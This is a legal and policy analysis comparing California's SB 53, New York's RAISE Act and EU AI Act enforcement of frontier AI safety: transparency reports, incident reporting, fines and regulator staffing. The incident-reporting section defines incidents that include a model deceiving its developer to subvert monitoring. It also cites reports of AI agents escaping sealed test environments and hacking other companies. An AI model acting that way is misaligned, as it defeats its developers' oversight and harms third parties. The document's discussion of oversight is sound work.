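All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Most of the required contents are simple facts, such as the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. They can put all this in a system card, which most leading developers already publish.

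A summary can be very short. A developer could report that its model stayed below the threshold for biological risk without giving the number of attempts, the elicitation method or any sample answers. The model reports required under the EU's Code of Practice must contain much more, but they go to the AI Office, while California's summaries are public. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures.

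Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, since publishing the details of a biology test could help an attacker. But an outside expert may need the redacted details to tell a hard test from an easy one.

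SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no report. The law partly fills this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

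The word "any" covers the assessments a developer has made, without obliging it to make a particular one. A developer whose framework promises a full assessment before staff start using a new model must carry out that assessment and summarise it for OES. If the framework promises only an informal review, OES will receive a summary of that.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same way, as one of four events:

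- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

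The fourth event does not count if it happens within an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

In California, a frontier developer must report an incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to OES need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents. From January 1, 2027, OES must give the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

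The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights is not in itself a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Newsday, 2026) mentions several cases in which developers' AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Without death or injury, such an escape is not a reportable loss of control. It could still qualify under the fourth category, but only if the agent deceived its developer and the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. That takes technical judgement, and the developer is the first to decide.

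Leaving out deception that a test was designed to provoke makes sense, because developers who had to report every such result as an incident would have an incentive not to run the tests. But it also means that OES may not hear promptly about a worrying result. It may not hear promptly about dangerous capabilities either. A developer whose new model crosses every biological threshold in its framework has no incident to report, although it must summarise the finding in its transparency report if it deploys the model.

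### False statements and whistleblowers

Frontier developers in California may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

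This ban could indirectly make the quality of a test an issue in court. For example, a developer might announce that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, when its only evidence is a test run with the biology filter on. Even if the test followed the framework exactly, the Attorney General could argue that the announcement was misleading and that relying on the test was unreasonable. To win, the state would need an expert who could explain the flaw. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the score without making a broad claim about what it proves.

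SB 53 also protects some of the people most likely to know about a bad or missing test. A "covered employee" is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include someone who runs biological evaluations. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have "reasonable cause" to believe the information shows such a violation or danger. If the employee proves that a protected disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

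Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out any officer or director whom an allegation concerns. These rules help reveal broken promises, but an employee who only thinks the company's tests are too weak is in a less certain position, because if the framework permits those tests, the employee has to rely on the part of the law about danger to the public. Staff outside the covered group can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

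### What differs in New York

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the original RAISE Act, repeats most of the Californian text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison, describes the framework and transparency report duties as identical. One small difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a Californian one must describe how the developer "approaches" it. Gluck suggests that "handles" may imply slightly more about what a developer does in practice, but doubts that the difference is substantive. "In detail" may be more useful to an enforcer because it gives a reason to reject a vague framework, although a detailed description of a weak test would still be acceptable.

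Incident reports are due much sooner, within 72 hours of the developer determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Developers therefore cannot wait until they finish investigating. Summaries of internal-use risk are due every three months by default, as in California, but a developer needs the state's agreement to follow a different schedule.

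New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded one names only owners of 50% or more. The statement also includes the developer's addresses and three contacts, but it doesn't cover how well anyone has tested the model. The developer must renew it every two years or after a material change, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the registration portal opened on November 10, 2026, and developers must register by January 1, 2027.

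The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but Spangler notes that New York's Attorney General has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development.

Most of the filings go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. From 2028 DIGIT must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the Act and cover anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Unlike OES, DIGIT also has a general power to make rules under the Act.

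### Whether New York could set evaluation standards by regulation

DIGIT may adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as rules on sending frameworks to the office or providing information after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls this rulemaking authority broad.

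Disclosure rules would be the easiest to justify. DIGIT could probably require developers to state, for each test, how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and how the evaluators elicited its abilities. It could present this requirement as a definition of "in detail". The rules would make it much easier for outsiders to spot a poor test, though they wouldn't require developers to run better ones.

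A regulation requiring a minimum quality of testing would have a weaker legal basis. The RAISE Act contains no duty to test to a given standard, so it is unclear which provision the regulation would implement. All the examples in the Act's rulemaking section also concern information. New York courts limit how far an agency can make policy, too. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health agency's indoor smoking rules, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. A developer could make a similar argument against testing standards, since lawmakers removed stricter safety duties from the RAISE Act before it took effect.

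New York's Department of Financial Services already requires banks and insurers to run annual penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a company's systems. But those cybersecurity rules are based on the department's wider powers over financial firms, which do not automatically extend to AI developers.

DIGIT could name some recognised evaluation standards and require each developer to publicly disclose whether it follows them and, if not, why. This compromise might survive a legal challenge. It would fit the existing duty to describe how a framework incorporates outside standards, and developers would remain free not to follow the named standards.

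### Why the states chose transparency

California first tried a stricter approach. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or similarly severe damage, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A developer with poor tests would have been vulnerable under the bill, because it could hardly have shown reasonable care.

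Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to rest on more evidence about what AI systems can do. SB 53 also covers only very large models, so the first objection cannot explain its form. The main change was from a duty to prevent unreasonable risk to a duty to disclose how the developer manages it.

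The second objection had more influence. Newsom asked a group of experts to study the subject. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the group published in June 2025, argued that policymakers lacked good evidence about AI risks, partly because developers held most of it, and that transparency would help produce it. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and supported third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events.

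The findings at the start of SB 53 cite the group's "sound principles" and follow its reasoning. They state that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore made an existing industry practice compulsory. It adopted the group's ideas on transparency, incidents and whistleblowers much more fully than the group's support for outside verification. The findings also address the limits of disclosure, stating that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

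SB 53 was easier to pass than its predecessor. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, an article for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips, calls SB 53 a "strategic shift" after critics found the earlier bill heavy-handed, and reports votes of 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly. In his signing statement, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

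New York ended up following it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version lawmakers passed in June 2025, was much closer to SB 1047. It banned developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. It also contained specific duties on testing:

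- The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail the procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk.
- The tests had to consider whether someone could misuse or modify the model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software, and whether it could escape control.
- The developer had to record its tests and results, as far as reasonably possible, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure.

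Even this text did not specify a minimum score or a particular method. But a record that lets others replicate a test exposes the test's weaknesses, and the ban on unreasonable risk gave developers a reason to find out what their models could do.

Governor Hochul objected in a memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her objection is reasonable for words like "unreasonable" and "appropriate", which leave developers unsure what the law requires, much as "state of the art" does in the EU. Lawmakers removed the ban and the replication rule and adopted California's text, although they could have answered her objection by writing more precise safety duties. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment because it reduced the "patchwork" of state rules and made expectations clearer for companies operating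 in several states.

### Whether a weak framework is enough

Suppose a large developer sets its biological threshold at the point where a model can guide a complete novice through every step of making a new pathogen. It promises to run one automated test per model, with one attempt at each question and the model's safeguards on throughout, and to invite outside evaluators "where appropriate". If it publishes this framework, runs the test and describes the result honestly, it seems to satisfy the central duties of both state laws, and neither state's Attorney General could bring a case merely because the test was bad.

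The laws may even encourage vague drafting. A vague promise carries much less risk of penalties than a precise one, so a careful company lawyer would advise replacing "we will run" with "we may consider". Developers that made detailed commitments when frameworks were voluntary now have a reason to make them less detailed.

Critics raised related concerns from the start. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the law gave up safety and liability provisions. By September 2026, Newsom had issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including an emergency shutoff, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*, attributes part of the order to concern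 that developers vouch for themselves under SB 53. The order called for recommendations by November 16, including on placing independent verification organisations inside AI companies, but did not change any developer's duties. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), experts were only to consider a shutoff and independent audits.

Supporters of the laws can reply that publication puts pressure on developers, because researchers, journalists, customers and legislators can compare the frameworks, and a developer with a conspicuously weak one has to defend it. This pressure probably works for large differences, such as a framework with no outside testing. It works less well for the number of attempts or the quality of elicitation, which a developer can leave out of the framework and few readers would know to look for.

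Another reply is that the laws stop developers from weakening their commitments in secret. Earlier commitments were voluntary, and developers could abandon them without telling anyone. Developers must now publish and justify each material change, so a company that drops a test before an important release has to disclose this within a month. Weakening a framework is then embarrassing but still legal, and the embarrassment matters less if competitors are weakening theirs at the same time.

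Supporters can also point out that most leading developers have already signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is more demanding. If a developer publishes a single framework for all three laws, the states can enforce the commitments it made under the Code too. But the Code requires developers to publish at most a summary of their European framework, so they can keep the detailed commitments in a document that only the AI Office sees.

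The most persuasive reply is that in 2025 the states had no agreed testing standard to write into law, and a bad one could have locked in tests that soon became useless. Disclosure gives legislators information for a later law, and the findings in SB 53 state that more legislation may be needed for smaller developers. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) also presents the two laws as a sign of how state regulation will "scale, converge, and settle". On this view, a weak framework is useful evidence that stricter rules are necessary. The argument depends on legislators acting on that evidence, and disclosure offers little protection against a model that causes harm before they do.

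### What two published frameworks promise

Two frameworks from the spring of 2025, before SB 53 became law, show how much detail developers were willing to commit to. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set numerical triggers for a full assessment. A model needed one if it was notably more capable than the last model fully assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The policy defined "notably more capable" as "4x or more in Effective Compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic also committed to testing versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities, and to considering the tools and techniques a realistic attacker would have.

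OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had no comparable interval or multiple. It divided tests into automated "scalable evaluations" and more expensive "deep dives", such as work with human experts, for further evidence. OpenAI aimed to measure the full ability an attacker could extract, using versions of the model that rarely refuse and the best available software around them. An internal advisory group would then judge whether the model had reached a threshold such as High. OpenAI also wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledged the change and met other conditions.

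An investigator with little expertise could check some of Anthropic's promises, such as the six-month interval, although someone would have to decide what counts as six months' worth of improvement. The fourfold trigger is harder to check, because only the developer has the data to calculate effective compute. OpenAI's choice of deep dives would be harder still to challenge, since the framework left much of it to the company's judgement. Neither document fixed the number of attempts at each task or the number of experts in a human trial, so even an expert would have had no clear promise to enforce on those points.

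A developer's more specific safety document may also not be the binding one. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A prosecutor checking whether Anthropic broke its commitments would therefore start with the compliance framework. The voluntary policy still has some legal weight in California, because SB 53 bans any misleading statement by a frontier developer about how it manages catastrophic risk.

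## What regulators may demand, inspect and punish

The European Commission can demand a developer's records, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to withdraw it. California and New York have no such powers over models. They rely mainly on lawsuits by their attorneys general, which carry much smaller penalties.

### Requests for information

The European Commission's powers range from requesting information to imposing penalties, and it need not use every one in turn. *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the documents a developer has to keep under the Act, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. If it doubted a virology test, it could ask for every prompt and answer, the number of attempts and the results of abandoned runs.

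Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers supply it. Officials also need to know what to ask for, and those unfamiliar with elicitation are unlikely to ask how the developer did it.

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the developer, before sending a request for information, seeking access to a model or requesting measures. These dialogues are optional, so a developer cannot insist on one to gain time.

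### Testing the model

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The Office may check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks from a systemic-risk model, without first having to find that information insufficient.

The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a tester's software send prompts to a model and collect the answers, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention model weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, fills this gap. Under it, the Commission may request:

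- the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. These probably include a filter that blocks answers about biology, or a limit on prompts per hour. SecureBio needed OpenAI's consent to test GPT-5.5 without its filter, whereas the Commission can demand this kind of access. If it had the weights, the computing power and the staff, it could also retrain a model to find out what an attacker could extract.

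The Commission may require a developer to switch off the logs that record the Commission's use of the model. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train later models to answer them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on August 10, 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began to apply.

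*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This may be correct, since Article 92 has no rule on timing, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. An organisation that has recently tested models under contract for developers may therefore have trouble qualifying, even though such work is one of the main ways to gain experience. Developers may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

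### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the panel may send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

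A majority of the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the AI Office two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures. The Office can ask for more information before the two weeks begin, and it may close the alert without acting. If it acts, a rapporteur and two other panel members advise the Commission.

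The panel cannot itself demand anything from a developer. If it needs information for one of its tasks, a third of its members must authorise the request, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The Office therefore controls much of the evidence the panel sees, although the panel can supply expertise that the Office lacks.

Companies that build products on a model can also prompt an investigation by complaining that its developer has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how to complain. National market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products in each member state, may also ask the Commission to use its powers. The Future of Life Institute suggests that these routes may be important because the Commission has promised to trust signatories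 of the Code of Practice more and to focus its monitoring of them more narrowly.

### Orders, commitments and urgent measures

The European Commission's *Article 93* covers three kinds of measure. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- mitigate a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
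- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

These are requests in name, but a developer that ignores one can be liable for a fine.

The Commission's power to order compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models to the state of the art, so the Commission has no express power to order a developer to repeat a poor evaluation. The official text is narrower here than Christoph's description, in which the power covers a developer's obligations in general. The Commission can still fine the developer for the breach, and the threat of a fine may be enough in practice. It might also argue that the general duty to cooperate in Article 53 requires a better test.

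The condition on mitigation orders matters more for evaluation capacity. The Commission can order mitigation only if the concern arises from an evaluation under Article 92, so it has to test the model or appoint someone who can. A developer's own report that its model gives novices substantial help with pathogens would not be enough on its own. An order to restrict or withdraw a model has no such express condition, but it is a drastic step, and the Commission would find it hard to defend as proportionate without strong technical evidence. Withdrawal would also have little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

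During a structured dialogue, a developer can avoid an order by offering to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if it gave misleading information or if its model's risks change significantly. Commitments are probably quicker than litigation, but they leave open what the state of the art required, so other developers learn less from the case.

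In urgent cases, the procedural regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one based on first appearances) that the developer has infringed the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The Commission's power to impose interim measures may face a legal challenge. The Act's articles on evaluations and fines authorise the Commission to adopt detailed procedures but do not mention interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only settles how it may do so in an emergency.

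### European fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
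- failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The official text, consolidated as of July 27, 2026, sets a single maximum for all four. Commentators differ on the second and fourth, and Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Those figures match a separate penalty in Article 99 of the Act, for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

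The difference matters because refusing to cooperate is far easier to prove than poor testing. The Commission can establish that a developer missed a deadline or denied access without having to assess any virology. With the lower maximum, a developer with a bad evaluation might have found it cheaper to hide the records than to hand them over. The single maximum weakens that incentive, although the Commission must still set a fine in proportion to the gravity and duration of the breach. It must also consider any commitments the developer has made, including under the Code of Practice.

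Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence, so the developer can dispute test methods in detail. The Commission generally has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

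### What the states can demand

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and cover missing or non-compliant documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of a developer's own framework. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, they apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

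Under the RAISE Act, New York's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act rules out private lawsuits, according to Morrison Foerster.

California's OES has little power to investigate. It must review the incident reports that developers send it, and may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. But SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary of internal-use risk. If a summary lacks detail, OES can ask for more, but the developer may decline.

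New York's DIGIT office can require further reports by regulation. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the office may also share risk summaries with the Attorney General. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one.

Both Attorneys General also have investigative powers that predate the AI laws. California's Government Code allows the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, to subpoena documents and testimony. In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows the Attorney General to issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A subpoena could cover test logs, internal emails and the unredacted versions of published documents, which developers must keep for five years. The recipient can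 contest it in court, and the Attorney General's lawyers need some idea of what is missing before they can describe it in a subpoena.

### Whether a state can inspect a model or stop its release

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials compel access to a model. The nearest substitute is a lawsuit, since civil procedure in both states lets one side ask to inspect and test items in the other's possession. An Attorney General could argue that a model is such an item. The developer would no doubt cite trade secrets and security, and the dispute could easily last longer than the model stays in commercial use.

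Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials stop a release because a model is dangerous. New York prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But that statement covers ownership and contact details, so a developer with a current statement can still release a dangerous model.

A court might still delay a release indirectly. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows the Attorney General to seek an injunction against unlawful business practices. If a developer's framework promised a biological test before every release, the Attorney General could ask a judge to block a release until the developer had run the test. This would be a new use of that law, and it would not work if the framework promised no test.

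| Power | European Commission | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes, under the Act | By subpoena | By subpoena, and some by regulation |
| Compel access to a model | Yes, including weights | No express power | No express power |
| Order mitigation | Yes, after its own evaluation | No express power | No express power |
| Stop a release on safety grounds | Yes, including by interim measures | No express power | No express power |
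| Impose a fine itself | Yes | No, a court must | Only for disclosure failures |

New York gave up some of its powers when it amended the RAISE Act. The version that lawmakers passed in June 2025 let the Attorney General see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState. The final text has no equivalent right, so an investigator has to use a subpoena. The amendment also removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state a direct reason to challenge a release. It cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

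California made a similar cut while SB 53 was still a bill, reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

### The maximum fines compared

If a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover broke its own framework and, in doing so, also failed to evaluate its model to the state of the art, the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of its turnover, or $1.5 billion. California could recover up to $1 million for a single violation. New York could recover up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

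| | Maximum for one violation | Share of turnover | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | About 11 days |
| California | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.006% | About 32 minutes |

State penalties apply to each violation, so twenty violations could cost the developer $20 million in California and $58 million in New York. A court would have to decide whether, for instance, leaving out one promised test for five models is one violation or five. California would still need to prove 1,500 violations, with the maximum penalty for each, to match the European figure.

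These are maximums, and a first European fine would probably be much lower. But a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model by a week, so a developer of this size could rationally decide to skip a promised test and pay the fine. The state laws therefore depend heavily on bad publicity and on developers' reluctance to break the law openly.

Under the EU AI Act, a start-up with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, because the maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover (here €6 million), whichever is higher. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for a company of that size unless it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue.

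### The threat of federal preemption

The federal government could remove even these state powers. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the US Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds that include interference with interstate commerce. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The RAISE Act covers only models with a link to New York, which MultiState suggests could help protect it against the interstate commerce claim. SB 53 has no such limit and may be more vulnerable to that claim.

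Congress could settle the matter by statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has continued to promote a single federal law to replace the states' different rules, but the RAISE Act is still due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

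## The staff and expertise of each regulator

The AI Office has a few dozen people in its safety unit to exercise its testing powers. California and New York have given the work to offices that specialise in other fields. The UK has a much larger testing team, but that team enforces none of the three laws.

### How many people work at the AI Office

In May 2024, the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that number. Some months after the launch, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review that it had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the total at more than 125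 in 2025. By July 2026 it was 145, according to a Commission official cited in Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Only about half of these people enforce the Act, because several of the office's six units instead promote AI, for example in robotics or health. The official told Soares that the regulation and compliance unit had 34 staff and the AI Safety unit, which evaluates advanced models, had 38.

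Other counts of the AI Safety unit differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on...*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave 36 in July 2026, and a New York Times article from September, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, gave about 40. Staff turnover or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain the differences. The larger totals are for the whole office, for which the European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gave the old figure of more than 125 after an update in May 2026 or later.

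The EU's AI Office may gain staff in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications by September 8, 2026 for about 40 contract jobs, mainly in the two enforcement units. The jobs depend on the EU's 2027 budget. They are probably the same posts as the 38 that, according to Soares, the Commission had proposed but not yet secured. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was already expanding by 38 people, which seems premature. The jobs include posts for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so not all the recruits would be evaluators.

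### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Voss argued in December 2024 that the two enforcement units needed at least 200 people. A later report by Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain chose that number, so it is best treated as a rough target. The two units had 72 people in July 2026, less than half that number, and would still be well short of it if all 40 new posts were filled.

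Readers can also judge these figures against the number of developers. The table uses the drafters' assumption of 5 to 15 developers with duties under the Code's safety chapter.

| Staff | Per developer, with 5 developers | Per developer, with 15 developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety unit, July 2026 (38) | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Both enforcement units, July 2026 (72) | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Both units with 40 more posts (112) | 22.4 | 7.5 |
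| Pour Demain's minimum for 2030 (160) | 32 | 10.7 |

With 15 developers, the AI Safety unit would have two or three people for each, including managers. Those people would have to follow every major model the developer released, across at least four kinds of risk. That may be enough staff to read the model reports and ask questions, but is unlikely to be enough to repeat many of the tests.

The two units also have other work. The AI Office enforces rules on banned uses of AI and on labelling AI-generated content for some products, including those a developer builds on its own model. Christoph adds that the Commission had more staff, and years of experience in competition cases, when it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Next Web reported that five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on May 18,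 2026, to warn that the AI Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

The office can partly compensate by choosing which developers to supervise most closely. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. This would put several people on each leading company but leave the rest with little supervision.

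Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the AI Safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Transformer reported that early recruits included researchers from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. A team with this background should be able to judge whether a developer's hacking test was realistic. Judging a virology test requires different knowledge, and the 2026 recruitment call is for specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as in manipulation and loss of control.

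### Why hiring is slow

The AI Office may hire only EU citizens, which excludes many American, British, Chinese and Indian researchers. Applicants under the 2026 call must also know two official EU languages and pass a general selection test run by the EU's personnel office. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six.

Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the AI Office would struggle to find enough European experts even if it had room to hire more people. Many leave for better-paid jobs in the United States, and others prefer cities with more AI companies than Brussels, such as London or Paris.

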